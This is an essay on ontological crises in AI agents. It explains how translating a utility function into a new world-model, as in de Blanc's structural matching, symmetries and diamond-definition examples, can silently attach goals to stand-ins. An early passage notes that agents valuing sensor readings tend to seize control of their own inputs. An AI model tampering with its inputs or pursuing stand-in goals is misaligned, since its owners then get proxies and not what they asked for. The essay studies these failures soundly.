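# How automatic translation of values into a new ontology can attach them to the wrong things

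## What does it mean for a value to land on the wrong thing?

In computer science, an ontology is the set of states, objects and relations that an agent uses to model the world, where an agent is any person or machine that acts to achieve a goal. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (Pärnpuu, 2016) distinguishes this sense, the one used here, from the philosophical sense, which is the study of what exists. People revise their ontologies when they learn physics or lose a religion, and a machine that learns may revise its own many times. The agent's goals were defined in the old ontology, so they need to be translated into the new one. Sometimes the translation completes smoothly but attaches the goal to something that nobody ever valued.

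In *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, de Blanc (2011) imagined an agent that knows classical physics and, like a thermostat, has the job of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In a simple gas, the average kinetic energy of an atom is exactly 3/2 times Boltzmann's constant times the temperature. The agent can therefore average the atoms' kinetic energies, calculate the temperature, and compare it with the target.

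Now the agent adopts quantum physics. Atoms are no longer clearly defined objects, and as de Blanc points out, the new ontology may not include them at all. The agent's rule for calculating temperature no longer has its inputs. But the region is as warm as it was before, and whoever set the target still wants it met. That warmth is the goal's referent, the thing in the world that the goal is about, and describing it in terms of atoms was only one way to identify it.

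Heat is also a common example of an easy translation. Pärnpuu, following the philosopher Jerry Fodor, lists the molecular theory of heat among the cases where a "bridge law", which links a term in one theory to a term in another, is enough. The two uses of the example are compatible because the bridge law links temperature to moving molecules, and the shift to quantum physics changes how those molecules are described. Pärnpuu also expects a move to the quantum level to require a wider understanding of quantum effects than a simple reduction provides.

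### Translating a utility function

A utility function gives each possible state a number measuring how much the agent values it. *Math for AI safety* (2026) describes the standard picture of an agent that maximises one. The agent cannot see the world's state directly. It gets a noisy observation and picks an action, and the world moves to a new state. To plan, the agent relies on a world-model made up of the probabilities that connect states with observations and a rule for how actions change states.

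An agent's model of the world may be wrong, as in the paper's example of a pizza drone with a mislabelled map. The drone has false beliefs, but its goal of "deliver to this address" still means something because its model still contains streets and addresses. A different problem arises when the list of possible states itself changes. De Blanc introduced the term "ontological crisis" for the situation of an agent whose goal uses the terms of an ontology it no longer believes.

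His remedy is a mapping, a rule that pairs states or objects of the new ontology with those of the old one. Call the mapping φ and the old utility function U. The new utility function U′ is then

U′(x) = U(φ(x)).

Each new state x gets the number that U assigns to the old state φ pairs with x. This is composing the two functions. The mapping has to run from new to old because U accepts only old states as input.

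Suppose the thermostat's old ontology had three states, "too cold", "just right" and "too hot", with utilities 0, 1 and 0. The new ontology also has three states, a, b and c, which the agent describes in quantum terms. The table compares two mappings between them. φ pairs every state correctly, while ψ represents the region as warmer than it is.

| New state | Actual condition of the region | Old state under φ | Utility | Old state under ψ | Utility |
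|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | below the target | too cold | 0 | just right | 1 |
| b | at the target | just right | 1 | too hot | 0 |
| c | above the target | too hot | 0 | too hot | 0 |

The mapping determines which state the agent pursues. With φ it steers the region into state b, while with ψ it chills the region into state a and keeps it there. Both utility functions are complete and consistent, and the arithmetic favours neither. U can't reveal the mistake, because it receives only old states and assigns 1 to "just right" whichever new state φ or ψ mapped to it.

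De Blanc lets the mapping return a probability for each old state, and the new utility is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. A state that counts as "just right" with probability 0.7 and "too hot" with probability 0.3 gets a utility of 0.7. Composition cannot restore a distinction that the mapping has dropped. For example, states b and c both get 0 under ψ, although b is exactly what the owner asked for.

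### Where the question came from, and some ways of dodging it

De Blanc considered avoiding the problem entirely by defining the agent's goal over its own sensory inputs, which stay the same whatever the agent believes about physics. The thermostat's goal would then be a certain thermometer reading. He found this unsatisfactory because the reading is only a proxy for what people care about. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, make the same objection more sharply, arguing that agents that score well on such a goal are likely to be the ones that seize control of their own inputs. For example, a warm hand held over the thermometer would produce the right reading without heating the room.

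Wei Dai (2012) applied the question to people in *Ontological crisis in humans*. Everyday human models of the world contain a self, other people and "dumb matter" as basic items, and human desires seem to apply to those items. None of them is a basic item in physics. Dai guessed that people cope by keeping their old ontology and values, and using physics only when they need a better prediction. He thought this clever, since nobody then has to say which movements of particles amount to pain. But he doubted that it could still work in a future where people have many copies of themselves or merge into group minds.

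There is some disagreement about what counts as an ontological crisis in humans. The LessWrong wiki entry *Ontological Crisis* gives loss of faith in God as a clear example. Dai had already objected that removing God from a world of selves, people and matter leaves the rest of the ontology unchanged, so the crisis is mild, if it is one at all. He seems right that the change is small. But a person whose main goal was to please God has lost what that goal referred to, so a small change in ontology can do a lot of damage if it removes the thing a person valued.

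MIRI studied the problem in machines under the name "ontology identification". Soares and Fallenstein posed the open technical problem of how to find a goal's ontology inside a separate model of the world. MIRI's *New report* (2015) announced a longer treatment by Soares, on agents that must learn about a universe larger than themselves and pursue goals in it. Eliezer Yudkowsky's reference page *Ontology identification* uses the term "utility rebinding" for the step that attaches an old utility function to new objects, and works through the example of an agent that values diamond. The version on the site Arbital, *Ontology identification problem*, separates two gaps in a designer's knowledge. The designer may not know what the valued thing is ultimately made of, or may know that but be unable to find the thing inside the agent's model.

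*The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that retraining the agent after each change doesn't address the problem when the categories themselves have changed meaning. Its example is "helpfulness", which it considers a different concept in a world full of machine-made misinformation. New data about what people prefer would still be expressed in the old vocabulary. The argument is strongest when nobody has the new vocabulary yet, as when a machine develops a new physics before its designers do. If people already understand the change, they can at least label new examples in the new terms, so retraining looks less hopeless than the paper suggests.

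### Three ways a translation can turn out

One possibility is that the value has nothing to attach to. Dai describes a robot that collects spare change around its owner's house and models the world in terms of everyday objects. A prankster replaces this model with one based on particle physics. The utility function is defined over coins with shapes and colours, so it throws an error and the robot crashes, even though the coins are still on the floor.

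Pärnpuu describes a worse case, a machine from the Middle Ages whose task is to wipe out disease by eradicating witches. With better knowledge, it would find bacteria and viruses but no witches. A commenter under Dai's post distinguished these cases by noting that learning an object is not real is much harder than learning it is not fundamental. A better mapping would fix the robot's goal, since coins have a counterpart in particle physics, though a complicated one. The goal of eradicating witches can't be mapped to anything real, but the aim of reducing disease behind it could survive.

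A translation can also produce several candidates. HyperPhysics' *What is Temperature?*, a teaching page, defines temperature by contact, so that blocks of copper, iron and aluminium are at the same temperature when they no longer pass net energy to one another. It separately describes "kinetic temperature", which depends on the motion of molecules. In classical physics the two agree, so the thermostat's designers never had to choose between them. In quantum physics they can differ. For example, two vibrating atoms in contact at the same temperature have different average kinetic energies if their frequencies differ.

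However, more than one candidate can be correct. Pärnpuu gives the example of two people who feel pain from the same heat while their brains are in different states. Both states are pain, so a mapping that kept only one would be wrong. An agent that sees several candidates can at least stop and ask its programmers, but *Ontology identification* points out that it must first locate them. If its goals describe programmers as things made of carbon atoms, and its new model contains only quantum fields, locating them raises the same translation problem.

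The remaining possibility is that the translation confidently settles on the wrong candidate. We can call such a candidate a stand-in, because the mapping puts it in place of the valued thing. For the thermostat, the obvious stand-in is kinetic energy, and liquid helium shows how far this can be from temperature. Physicists measure the average kinetic energy of helium atoms by scattering neutrons from them, and quote it in kelvins for convenience. *Microscopic dynamics and Bose-Einstein condensation in liquid helium* (2022) brings together measurements showing that this energy drops sharply when the liquid cools past 2.17 K and then approaches 14 K at low temperature. It does not go to zero, because in quantum physics atoms keep some motion however cold they get.

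The classical rule takes two thirds of that figure as the temperature, which gives about 9 K for a liquid that is colder than 2.17 K. An agent that used this rule to control temperature would be satisfied with helium at 1 K if asked for 9 K. If asked for 4 K, it would judge a sample already at 4 K to be far too hot and cool it without ever stopping, since the reading cannot fall much below 9 K. Its measurements of kinetic energy would be accurate throughout, and it would assign every state a definite utility.

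The rest of the discussion concerns this kind of failure, which is the hardest of the three to notice. When a robot crashes, anyone can see it lying on the floor. An agent with too many candidates may hesitate or send a query. An agent with a stand-in goes on planning and acting, and by its own measure it may be doing very well. Pärnpuu remarks that an evaluation that has gone wrong need not produce any error, since it "might still give results, even if they are skewed". He also reprints an informal ranking of ontological crises by danger. An agent that can no longer understand the world is rated "none", while a utility function that has survived with a lot of noise added gets the top rating, "maximal", because the change is difficult to detect. The ranking is a judgement that rests on no data, and noise is not quite the same as a wrong referent, but the same reasoning applies to a bad translation,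 which is more dangerous the more it looks like a good one.

### Choosing a mapping automatically

A person could write out the mapping by hand for a thermostat with three states. De Blanc notes that this requires an ontology the programmer can understand, which is not a safe assumption when a machine has learned the ontology from experience. This is why people are interested in automatic methods, which look for the right mapping without a person specifying it.

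A structural mapping pairs the parts of two ontologies in a way that preserves the relations among them. For example, if heating turns new state A into new state B, it should also turn the old state paired with A into the old state paired with B. A one-to-one pairing that preserves every relation is an isomorphism. Two different ontologies seldom allow one, so de Blanc's method searches for the pairing that comes closest.

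A nearest-match mapping pairs each old concept with the new one most similar to it by some measure, such as how often the two apply in the same situations. Unless someone sets a minimum score, it returns a match even when the best candidate is poor.

Both methods check for something that usually accompanies the right referent, a shared pattern in one case and a high score in the other, rather than checking the referent itself. A mapping is faithful if it keeps a value attached to what the value was about, and convenient if a person or algorithm chose it because it scores well or is easy to find. A mapping can be both. For example, reading temperature off kinetic energy is convenient and faithful in a warm, thin gas, but convenient and unfaithful in conditions like those of cold liquid helium. An agent that had tested this mapping only on warm gases would not have seen it fail.

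The definition of "faithful" applies only so far as there is a fact about what the value was about. In the discussion of *Implications of automated ontology identification*, a post on the Alignment Forum, one side held that a safety guarantee would have nothing to guarantee unless a concept such as diamond had a true boundary. The other side replied that the boundary need not settle every case. If a machine takes a diamond apart molecule by molecule and puts it together again, it can remain an open question whether it is still the same diamond. The reply seems sound, and it weakens the idea of faithfulness very little. Some borderline cases may have no right answer, but helium at 1 K is not at 9 K on anyone's understanding of warmth, and a mapping that treats it as though it were no longer tracks what the value was about.

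## How does a search for the closest structural match work, and when does it mislead?

De Blanc described a complete procedure for finding a mapping and tried it on an example small enough to check by hand. He called the method ad hoc and hoped it would start discussion of the question rather than settle it. He expected that, in practice, before anyone switched the agent on, a programmer would write a utility function for one simple ontology and the method would translate it into every other ontology the agent might come to believe. Nobody is likely to inspect each translation, so the search criterion matters a lot.

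### What the search has to work with

The procedure covers only finite state models. Such a model has a finite set of hidden states, which the agent never observes directly. At each step, the agent outputs a motor symbol, such as "left" or "right", the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor symbol. Both the new state and the sensor symbol can depend partly on chance.

The model consists of a transition matrix Tˣ for each motor symbol x and one output matrix A. Each column of Tˣ gives the probabilities of the next states from one current state. Each column of A gives the probabilities of the sensor symbols in one state. A model with four states, two motor symbols and three sensor symbols therefore has two 4-by-4 transition matrices and one 3-by-4 output matrix.

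The old ontology O₀ and the new ontology O₁ have separate matrices but share the motor and sensor symbols, which de Blanc treats as properties of the agent's body. The mapping φ is also a matrix. Each column gives the probabilities that one new state corresponds to each old state.

De Blanc set three requirements for φ. It should depend only on the structure of the two models, not on the names of their states. If the models are isomorphic, φ should be an isomorphism, and if they are nearly isomorphic, φ should nearly be one. He argued for the last requirement by saying that both ontologies model the same reality, so each should resemble reality and therefore the other. This inference is weaker than it looks, because two accurate models of the same thing can have very little structure in common, as with a railway map and a geological map of Wales.

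None of the requirements involves the utility function, so the search produces the same φ whatever the agent values. It gives no extra weight to the states that matter most to the agent's owner.

### Scoring a mapping

To measure how close φ comes to an isomorphism, de Blanc borrowed bisimulation from computer science. Two systems are bisimilar if each can simulate the other step by step, so an outside observer could not tell them apart. According to *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024), the idea became central to the formal checking of computer systems in the 1980s, and Larsen and Skou extended it to systems that involve chance in 1989.

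Simulation in both directions requires a second matrix, β, that translates old states into new ones. De Blanc calls it φ⁻¹, although it need not be a true inverse. To test the pair, one translates a new state into the old ontology with φ, applies action x there, and translates the result back with β. The combined matrix βT₀ˣφ, read from right to left, should be close to T₁ˣ, the new model's own prediction. The same test applies in the other direction. The sensor predictions should also agree, so A₀φ should be close to A₁, and A₁β close to A₀.

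The score adds up all the mismatches:

Score(φ, β) = Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ βT₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣβ) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁β)

The formula printed in the paper has an extra factor in the two sensor terms, so the matrix dimensions don't match. The terms above follow de Blanc's description in words instead.

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. For a true distribution p and an approximation q, it is Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ/qᵢ), and de Blanc sums it over the columns of the two matrices. It is zero when the columns agree. If an outcome is certain, the divergence is log 2, or about 0.69, when the approximation gives that outcome a probability of one half, and infinite when the approximation gives it a probability of zero.

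In an online discussion of *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, a reader asked why its author, Peter de Blanc, had chosen this measure, since D(p ‖ q) and D(q ‖ p) generally differ, and whether an AI that used it would behave erratically when it changed ontologies. De Blanc doesn't defend the choice in the paper, but the problem is smaller than it sounds. He always treats the models' own columns as the truth and the translated columns as the approximation, and he includes both directions of translation. Exchanging the two ontologies, along with φ and β, therefore doesn't change the total.

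The search uses hill-climbing. It starts from random values for φ and β, makes small changes, and keeps those that improve the score until no small change helps. The result may be the best mapping, or only a local optimum, which scores higher than similar mappings but lower than the best one.

### A corridor with one cell too many

De Blanc's test case is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four cells. It can step left or right, and a step into an end wall leaves it where it is. Its sensors tell it whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere in between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells.

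The program found several local optima. The table gives the best result of ten runs, along with the chance that each cell comes back as itself after φ translates it into the old ontology and β translates it back. The second-to-last column changes the goal to the third cell from the left, a case de Blanc did not try.

| New cell, from the left | Old cell under φ | Utility if the goal is the right end | Utility if the goal is the old third cell | Chance of surviving the round trip |
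|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | first | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | second | 0 | 0 | 0.715 |
| 3 | second (0.503) or third (0.496) | 0 | 0.496 | 0.276 |
| 4 | third | 0 | 1 | 0.715 |
| 5 | fourth | 1 | 0 | 1 |

For the original goal, this gives the result de Blanc wanted, with the agent valuing only the right end. But that goal is easy, because the right end has a unique sensor reading in both ontologies. An agent could find it by looking for the state with that reading and ignoring the transitions. The cells in between all give the same reading, so matching them depends on the transitions.

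Suppose the agent's charging socket is in the third of the four cells, and its goal is to stand there. Under φ the fourth of the five cells has utility 1 and the third has about 0.5, so the agent goes to the fourth. This is correct if the cell it had overlooked is to the left of the socket, because the socket is then in the fourth cell. If the overlooked cell is to the right, the socket is still in the third cell, and the agent will stop one cell past it and stay there because that cell has the highest utility.

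The mapping almost certainly pairs the new fourth cell with the old third cell, and the new second cell with the old second cell. Nearly all the uncertainty falls on the middle cell, as though it were the one the agent had overlooked. That is a reasonable guess for a corridor that looks the same from both ends, but the models contain no information about which cell was overlooked.

De Blanc observed that a round trip between the ontologies nearly recovers the initial information. This is true of a trip from the old ontology to the new and back, where each of the four cells returns as itself with a probability of at least 0.85. But when the trip starts in the new ontology, the middle of the five cells returns as itself with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to return as the cell on its left (0.360) or the one on its right (0.355).

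Some loss is unavoidable. The chances of survival in the table are the diagonal entries of the matrix βφ. Their sum equals the sum of the diagonal entries of φβ, because the order of multiplication doesn't affect this sum. φβ has only four diagonal entries, none greater than 1, so the five chances can add up to at most 4. De Blanc's add up to about 3.7. A search can spread the loss across the cells or concentrate it, and here it concentrated most of it in one cell. If somebody values that cell, the high chances of survival for the other four don't make up for its low one.

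The predictions are wrong in the same place. A step right from the second cell should lead to the third, but when translated through the old model, de Blanc's matrices give the fourth cell a probability of 0.715 and the third only 0.283. The old corridor is one step shorter, and no choice of φ can make up for the difference.

### Why a symmetry leaves the value undecided

In the corridor, the search had too little information to place one cell. It can also have too little information to distinguish two complete translations, one of which reverses the agent's values. This happens whenever the old model has a symmetry, which is a way to relabel its states without changing any transition or output probabilities.

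The matrix σ represents the relabelling. Because the relabelling is a symmetry, σ⁻¹T₀ˣσ = T₀ˣ for every action x, and A₀σ = A₀. If we replace any pair of translations φ and β with σφ and βσ⁻¹, the four parts of the score behave as follows.

- Simulating the new model in the old one gives βσ⁻¹T₀ˣσφ, which equals βT₀ˣφ, exactly as before.
- The predicted sensor readings for new states are A₀σφ, which equals A₀φ.
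- Simulating the old model in the new one gives σ(φT₁ˣβ)σ⁻¹. This is the earlier prediction with its rows and columns relabelled. Since the same relabelling leaves T₀ˣ unchanged, the divergence sums the same terms in a different order.
- The predicted readings for old states are A₁βσ⁻¹, which is A₁β with its columns relabelled. The same relabelling leaves A₀ unchanged, so the sum is again the same.

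So φ and σφ always have equal scores, but the translated utility functions U(φ(x)) and U(σ(φ(x))) differ unless U gives the same value to states that σ exchanges. The search therefore determines the agent's new values only up to σ. More computing power would not help, because even a perfect search would find a tie.

For example, suppose an agent's old ontology has two states for a sealed box, "diamond in the box" and "glass in the box", which the agent values at 1 and 0. The agent can tilt the box or look at it, but neither action changes the contents, and its sensors show a closed box either way. Swapping the two states is therefore a symmetry. The new ontology also has two states, which describe the contents as different arrangements of atoms, and the actions and sensors work as before.

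One mapping pairs the carbon lattice with the diamond, and the other pairs it with the glass. Both score zero, the best possible score. A designer could easily choose the correct mapping by reading the descriptions of the new states, but those descriptions are names, which de Blanc's first requirement excludes.

An agent in this position would do better to hedge by giving each new state a one-half probability of being the diamond, but the score penalizes this. The contents of the box never change, and a hedged translation doesn't preserve the information about what they are. From each state, it therefore predicts an even split between the two states, where the model gives one outcome with certainty. With two states and two directions of translation, the penalty is 4 log 2, about 2.8, for each action. Both confident mappings score better than the hedged one, and which of them a hill-climber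 reaches depends on its random starting values.

A difference that no action or sensor can reveal still matters to the owner of the box. De Blanc rejected goals about sensory inputs because he wanted agents to care about the world that produces those inputs. But a structural search can favour one hidden state over another only if the difference between them affects the model's predictions.

*Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable* (2013) proves a related result about learning such a model from scratch. The probabilities of three consecutive observations are in general enough to recover how the hidden states follow one another and what observations each produces, "up to label swapping of the hidden states". Swapping the labels doesn't affect predictions, but it can attach an agent's values to the wrong states, because a utility function is a list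 of numbers attached to those labels. An agent can avoid this if the states produce different readings and it values them for those readings, but not if it has only their names. Philosophers have made a similar argument that every word in a language could change its referent without changing which sentences are true.

### The corridor in a mirror

In De Blanc's setup, the corridor has no symmetry because "left" and "right" mean the same thing in both ontologies. If the agent also got new motors and sensors, and wasn't told which new symbols correspond to which old ones, the search would have to match the symbols as well as the states. De Blanc left this case for future extensions of his algorithm.

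The search can match the states, commands and sensors correctly or in mirror image. The mirrored mapping pairs the old right end with the new left end, the old "right" command with the new "left" command, and the sensors in the same way. Both mappings predict equally well, and the proof above still applies if σ relabels the symbols along with the states. Under the mirrored mapping, an agent that wanted to stand at the right end walks to the left end and stays there.

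Researchers in reinforcement learning, where programs learn by trial and error to collect a numerical reward, normally welcome symmetries like this. *MDP Homomorphic Networks* (Van der Pol, Worrall and colleagues, 2020) uses the standard task of balancing a pole on a moving cart. A pole falling to the left needs the same response as one falling to the right, but in the opposite direction, so a network with this symmetry built in can apply what it learned on one side to the other. In the paper's experiments, these networks learned faster than networks without the symmetry.

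The symmetry does no harm there because the reward, as well as the transitions, stays the same when the states and actions are flipped, as their definition requires. An upright pole is equally good on either side. In the corridor, only the transitions are symmetric. A structural search checks the transitions but can't check the reward in the new ontology, since that is what the agent is trying to work out.

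Graded versions of bisimulation run into the same obstacle. A bisimulation metric gives any two states a distance, so that states can be nearly equivalent instead of simply equivalent or not. For processes without actions, Calo and colleagues give it as the solution of

d(x, y) = (1 − γ)|r(x) − r(y)| + γ min Σ p(x′, y′) d(x′, y′)

Here r is a number attached to each state, usually its reward, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. The minimum runs over all ways p, consistent with both sets of transition probabilities, of pairing the possible next states of x with those of y. Calo and colleagues showed that this is an optimal transport distance, which measures the least work needed to move one distribution onto another.

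In the sealed box example, the distance between the diamond and the glass depends entirely on what r stands for. If r is the sensor reading, the distance is zero. If r is the reward, the distance satisfies d = (1 − γ) + γd, so d = 1, the maximum these rewards allow. But using the reward requires someone to have already assigned rewards to the states. According to the survey *Optimal Transport Meets Reinforcement Learning* (2026), metrics of this kind motivate methods for learning representations that merge bisimilar states. Merging saves effort when r contains everything anyone cares about, but otherwise it can remove a distinction that somebody valued.

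### Exact ties and near ties

The sealed box is an artificial case. An agent that could open it and scratch the contents would soon break the symmetry, because diamond and glass respond differently. So how often do real models have symmetries?

In *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations*, Syrota, Lopez I Serrano and colleagues (2026) answered this question for a related problem. Two AI models have learned internal representations of the same kind of data, and the task is to match points in one to points in the other without any example pairs. The search can use only the distances between points and how densely the points are distributed. They proved that the maps preserving both are exactly those that combine the true alignment with a symmetry of the data. If there are several such maps, a search may return any of them.

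Symmetry can make an alignment ambiguous, as with points on a sphere. If the points are spread evenly, every rotation is a symmetry, so every orientation fits equally well. Concentrating the points around one spot leaves only rotations about that spot and reflections through it. With three suitably placed concentrations of different sizes, no symmetry is left, so the alignment is unique.

A density typically has no symmetry, because an arbitrarily small bump at one point, without a matching bump at the point's mirror image, destroys it. Syrota and colleagues proved that, on any data space meeting their assumptions, a slight change can always remove the symmetries, and a sufficiently slight change cannot create one where there was none. Exact ties should therefore be rare in messy, natural data.

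But the theorem offers limited reassurance, for two reasons. First, some common training methods spread representations evenly over a sphere, which creates the symmetry that makes alignment impossible when only distances on that sphere are available. Second, and more important for ontological crises, the theorem assumes that both models describe the same data space without error. That assumption fails when an agent changes its ontology because the old one was wrong. For example, no relabelling can make a four-cell corridor match a five-cell one exactly.

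A unique best match is also of little use if the search doesn't find it. One matching method pairs the points of two shapes to distort the distances between points as little as possible. Finding the best pairing is computationally intractable in general, so practical programs return local optima. In *Gromov-Wasserstein at Scale, Beyond Squared Norms*, Houry, Feydy and Vialard (2026) used this method to match a three-dimensional figure of a person with raised arms to one of a person running, starting from 500 random positions.

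The searches ended in 25 different local optima, and 82% of the starts led to the best eight. The optima corresponded to permutations of the body parts, mainly swaps of left and right. Human bodies are nearly symmetric, so pairing a left arm with a right one preserves most of the distances.

In this experiment the best-scoring optimum was also the correct one, and more starts ended there than anywhere else. This supports running a search many times and keeping the best result, as de Blanc did with his ten runs. Repeating the search doesn't help when the model is exactly symmetric, or when the old model's mistakes give the wrong pairing a slightly better score. When Houry and colleagues needed a particular alignment, they specified five pairs of matching points, at the top of the skull and the tips of the arms and legs, and started the search from those rather than rely on the score.

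Robotics researchers have met the same difficulty in methods much closer to de Blanc's. In *Learning Cross-Domain Correspondence for Control with Dynamics Cycle-Consistency*, Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2020) trained neural networks to translate between robots, or between a real robot arm and a simulated one. With a good translation, the program can translate a state and an action into the second system, predict the next state there, and get the translation of the state that actually followed in the first. This is one direction of de Blanc's test, with learned networks in place of matrices.

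They chose this test because a wrong match can still pass a round trip. One network can translate a robot's state at one moment into the other robot's state at the next moment, and a second network can translate it back perfectly. They also warned against training the predictor together with the translator, since the two can learn to turn everything into zero, which makes the predictions always agree. De Blanc's method avoids this problem because its transition matrices stay fixed during the search.

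A translation can pass a check of the dynamics and still be wrong. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2022), in *Weakly Supervised Correspondence Learning*, consider two robots that have each followed two paths, A and B. A translation can send the first robot's A to the second robot's B and the first robot's B to the second robot's A, or send both of the first robot's paths to the same path, and still have zero error by Zhang and colleagues' test. They also found that small errors at each step add up over longer sequences. In the corridor, for example, an agent at the left end that plans with the old model expects to reach the right end in three steps, but after three steps it is one cell short.

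To fix this, they had people label some pairs of states as similar or dissimilar in one simple respect. People can easily see whether a four-legged and a five-legged robot are in the same place, even though they would find it hard to judge whether all the joint angles correspond. With these labels and a check over several steps instead of one, their method outperformed the earlier ones. As with Houry and colleagues' landmarks, the improvement came partly from information that was not in the structure of either system.

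An agent could check its old model for symmetries and ask for help when it finds one, which is trivial for the sealed box. In general, according to *Expert-Guided Symmetry Detection in Markov Decision Processes* (2021), Narayanamurthy and Ravindran showed in 2008 that finding all the symmetries of a decision model automatically is as hard as determining whether two networks are identical apart from their labels. In the 2021 paper's method, an expert proposes a symmetry and the data are used to check it, which is easier. A test for exact symmetries would also miss near-symmetries, like the one between a person's left and right arms.

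### Taking the mapping from the evidence

Some readers doubted that comparing structures was the right place to start. One commenter in the discussion of *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems by Peter de Blanc* thought that changing ontologies raised so many hard philosophical problems that searching for specific algorithms seemed "doomed or at least highly premature". That may be too harsh, since people can at least find out exactly where an explicit algorithm fails.

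Thomas Colthurst made two more specific objections in 2013. The one he considered minor is that the agent shouldn't have to construct φ at all, because evidence strong enough to make it adopt a new ontology will usually also indicate how the new ontology relates to the old one. Special relativity, for example, replaced the unlimited range of velocities with one that ends at the speed of light, and it came with rules for combining velocities and for working out how an acceleration changes them.

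This objection seems more serious than Colthurst thought. An agent might learn that its corridor has five cells by dropping a marker, taking one step from the second cell, and finding itself somewhere that was not yet the third. It then knows which cell it had overlooked, and therefore where the charging socket is. De Blanc's procedure discards this knowledge and tries to reconstruct the mapping from the two finished models. The objection is weaker when there is no such history, for example when an agent replaces its whole model with one trained separately on new data. De Blanc's method would be most useful in that situation, and also hardest to check.

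Colthurst's main objection concerns the formula U′(x) = U(φ(x)). Suppose an agent is on a line with positions 0 to 9, and its utility is its position. It then learns to distinguish 100 positions, 0 to 99. The natural φ divides by ten and rounds down, so positions 30 to 39 all get a utility of 3, and utility jumps to 4 at position 40. The owner would expect utility to rise steadily along the line. Instead, an agent at position 30 has no reason to move to 39, although it wanted to get as far along the line as it could.

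Composition need not produce steps. Since φ gives probabilities, the averaged utility can rise smoothly if those probabilities shift smoothly from one old state to the next. This happens to some extent in De Blanc's corridor. If the agent values the four old cells at 1, 2, 3 and 4, the five new cells get about 1, 2, 2.5, 3 and 4. But the score does not reward smoothness. The middle cell gets an intermediate value because the search could not determine which old cell it matches, and a more certain mapping would have sharper steps.

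Colthurst proposed choosing U′ by a separate criterion. U′ should be the most plausible utility function on the new ontology that meets one condition: for each old state, its average over the new states that φ pairs with that state must equal the old state's utility. On the line, the function x/10 − 0.45 meets this condition. Its average over positions 30 to 39, for example, is 3. The function increases steadily, and subtracting 0.45 everywhere doesn't change the agent's choices.

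"Meta-preferences", or preferences about what one's preferences should be like, make one utility function more plausible than another. Colthurst suggested three: utility functions should be smooth, so that states one action can connect have similar utilities; they should respect the symmetries of the agent's actions; and a short, fast program should be able to compute them. He did not think mathematics could supply the rest. If a robot is cautious about one resource and then discovers another, only its meta-preferences, or knowledge about how far one can replace the other, could make it cautious about the new one too, and its designer has to decide whether it should be.

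This is a sensible way to fill in detail that the old ontology lacked, but it cannot repair a wrong match. When φ pairs each old state with exactly one new state, every average covers a single state, and the condition forces U′(x) = U(φ(x)), so meta-preferences have no effect. In the sealed box, Colthurst's procedure would therefore not correct a mapping that exchanges the diamond and the glass. If the condition were relaxed, his preference for symmetry would change the result but not improve it, because a utility function that respects the symmetry of the box must value the glass as much as the diamond.

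## How could an agent that values diamond come to value a look-alike?

De Blanc's search compares two whole models. Another approach is to describe the valued thing so precisely that a program can find it again in any new model. Yudkowsky chose diamond as the test case because it seems easy to define. The definition on Arbital measures diamond by counting the carbon atoms that are covalently bonded (joined by shared electrons) to four other carbon atoms.

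A new model may have no entry for "carbon", so Yudkowsky suggests replacing the word with a pattern. A program then looks for a thing W made of six smaller things X, near six things Y and six things Z. Shared Xs must bind each W to four similar Ws in a tetrahedral arrangement. In present-day physics, the Xs are electrons, the Ys are protons and the Zs are neutrons. Because the pattern doesn't use these names, the same program can run again each time the agent revises its model.

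The program must be able to read the agent's model. If that model is an arbitrary piece of software that predicts a webcam's output, it could represent atoms in any format, or it might not represent them at all. Yudkowsky hopes to restrict the agent to models written in a known language of objects, causes and categories. But even with a perfectly readable model, the program finds whatever fits the description, and things other than diamond fit it too.

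A diamond made of antimatter would fit the description as it stands. An atom of anticarbon would have six positrons around six antiprotons and six antineutrons, and as far as physicists know, such atoms would bond just as carbon atoms do. But the crystal would annihilate on contact with ordinary matter.

### Dropping one clause at a time

Many more things qualify if a programmer leaves out a clause, or if the search accepts candidates that meet only most of them.

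If the agent's definition of diamond omits carbon's six electrons, silicon qualifies, and so do germanium and grey tin, the form tin takes in the cold. Their atoms have 14, 32 and 50 electrons, but each bonds to four others in the same pattern as in diamond. Sunada (2019), in *Diamond Twin*, uses the word "diamond" for the network itself, ignoring its size and the physical character of its atoms. That convention is sensible in geometry, but an agent that adopted it would count the silicon in a computer chip as diamond.

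If the four neighbours no longer have to be similar to the central atom, compounds of two elements qualify. In cubic boron nitride, each boron atom has four nitrogen neighbours and each nitrogen atom has four boron neighbours. Boron has five electrons and nitrogen seven, so the average is six, as in carbon. A program that averaged electron counts over small regions would not distinguish cubic boron nitride from diamond.

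The pattern can also repeat at a much larger scale than in a crystal of atoms. Posnjak, Yin and colleagues (2023), in *Diamond-lattice photonic crystals assembled from DNA origami*, folded DNA into four-armed pieces that joined into diamond's lattice. The lattice repeats every 170 nanometres, nearly 480 times the distance in real diamond. These crystals meet the description if it specifies only how the units connect, and not what they are made of.

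If the definition of diamond no longer requires each carbon atom to bind to four others, it also includes graphite, where each atom binds to three. Graphite is still carbon, but an agent that valued it as diamond would have no reason to turn pencil leads into diamonds.

### Another crystal that meets the original definition

Carbon atoms can form at least two repeating patterns in which each atom binds to four others. One is ordinary diamond, and another is lonsdaleite, or hexagonal diamond. According to Scientific American's *Fresh claim of making elusive ‘hexagonal’ diamond is the strongest yet*, both consist of buckled honeycomb layers, but the stacking repeats every three layers in ordinary diamond and every two in lonsdaleite. Researchers predicted lonsdaleite in 1962 and reported finding it in a meteorite in 1967. Others argued for decades that such samples were only ordinary diamond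 with many defects. In 2026, a team at Zhengzhou University made millimetre-sized pieces whose X-ray patterns contained the peaks that distinguish lonsdaleite from defective ordinary diamond.

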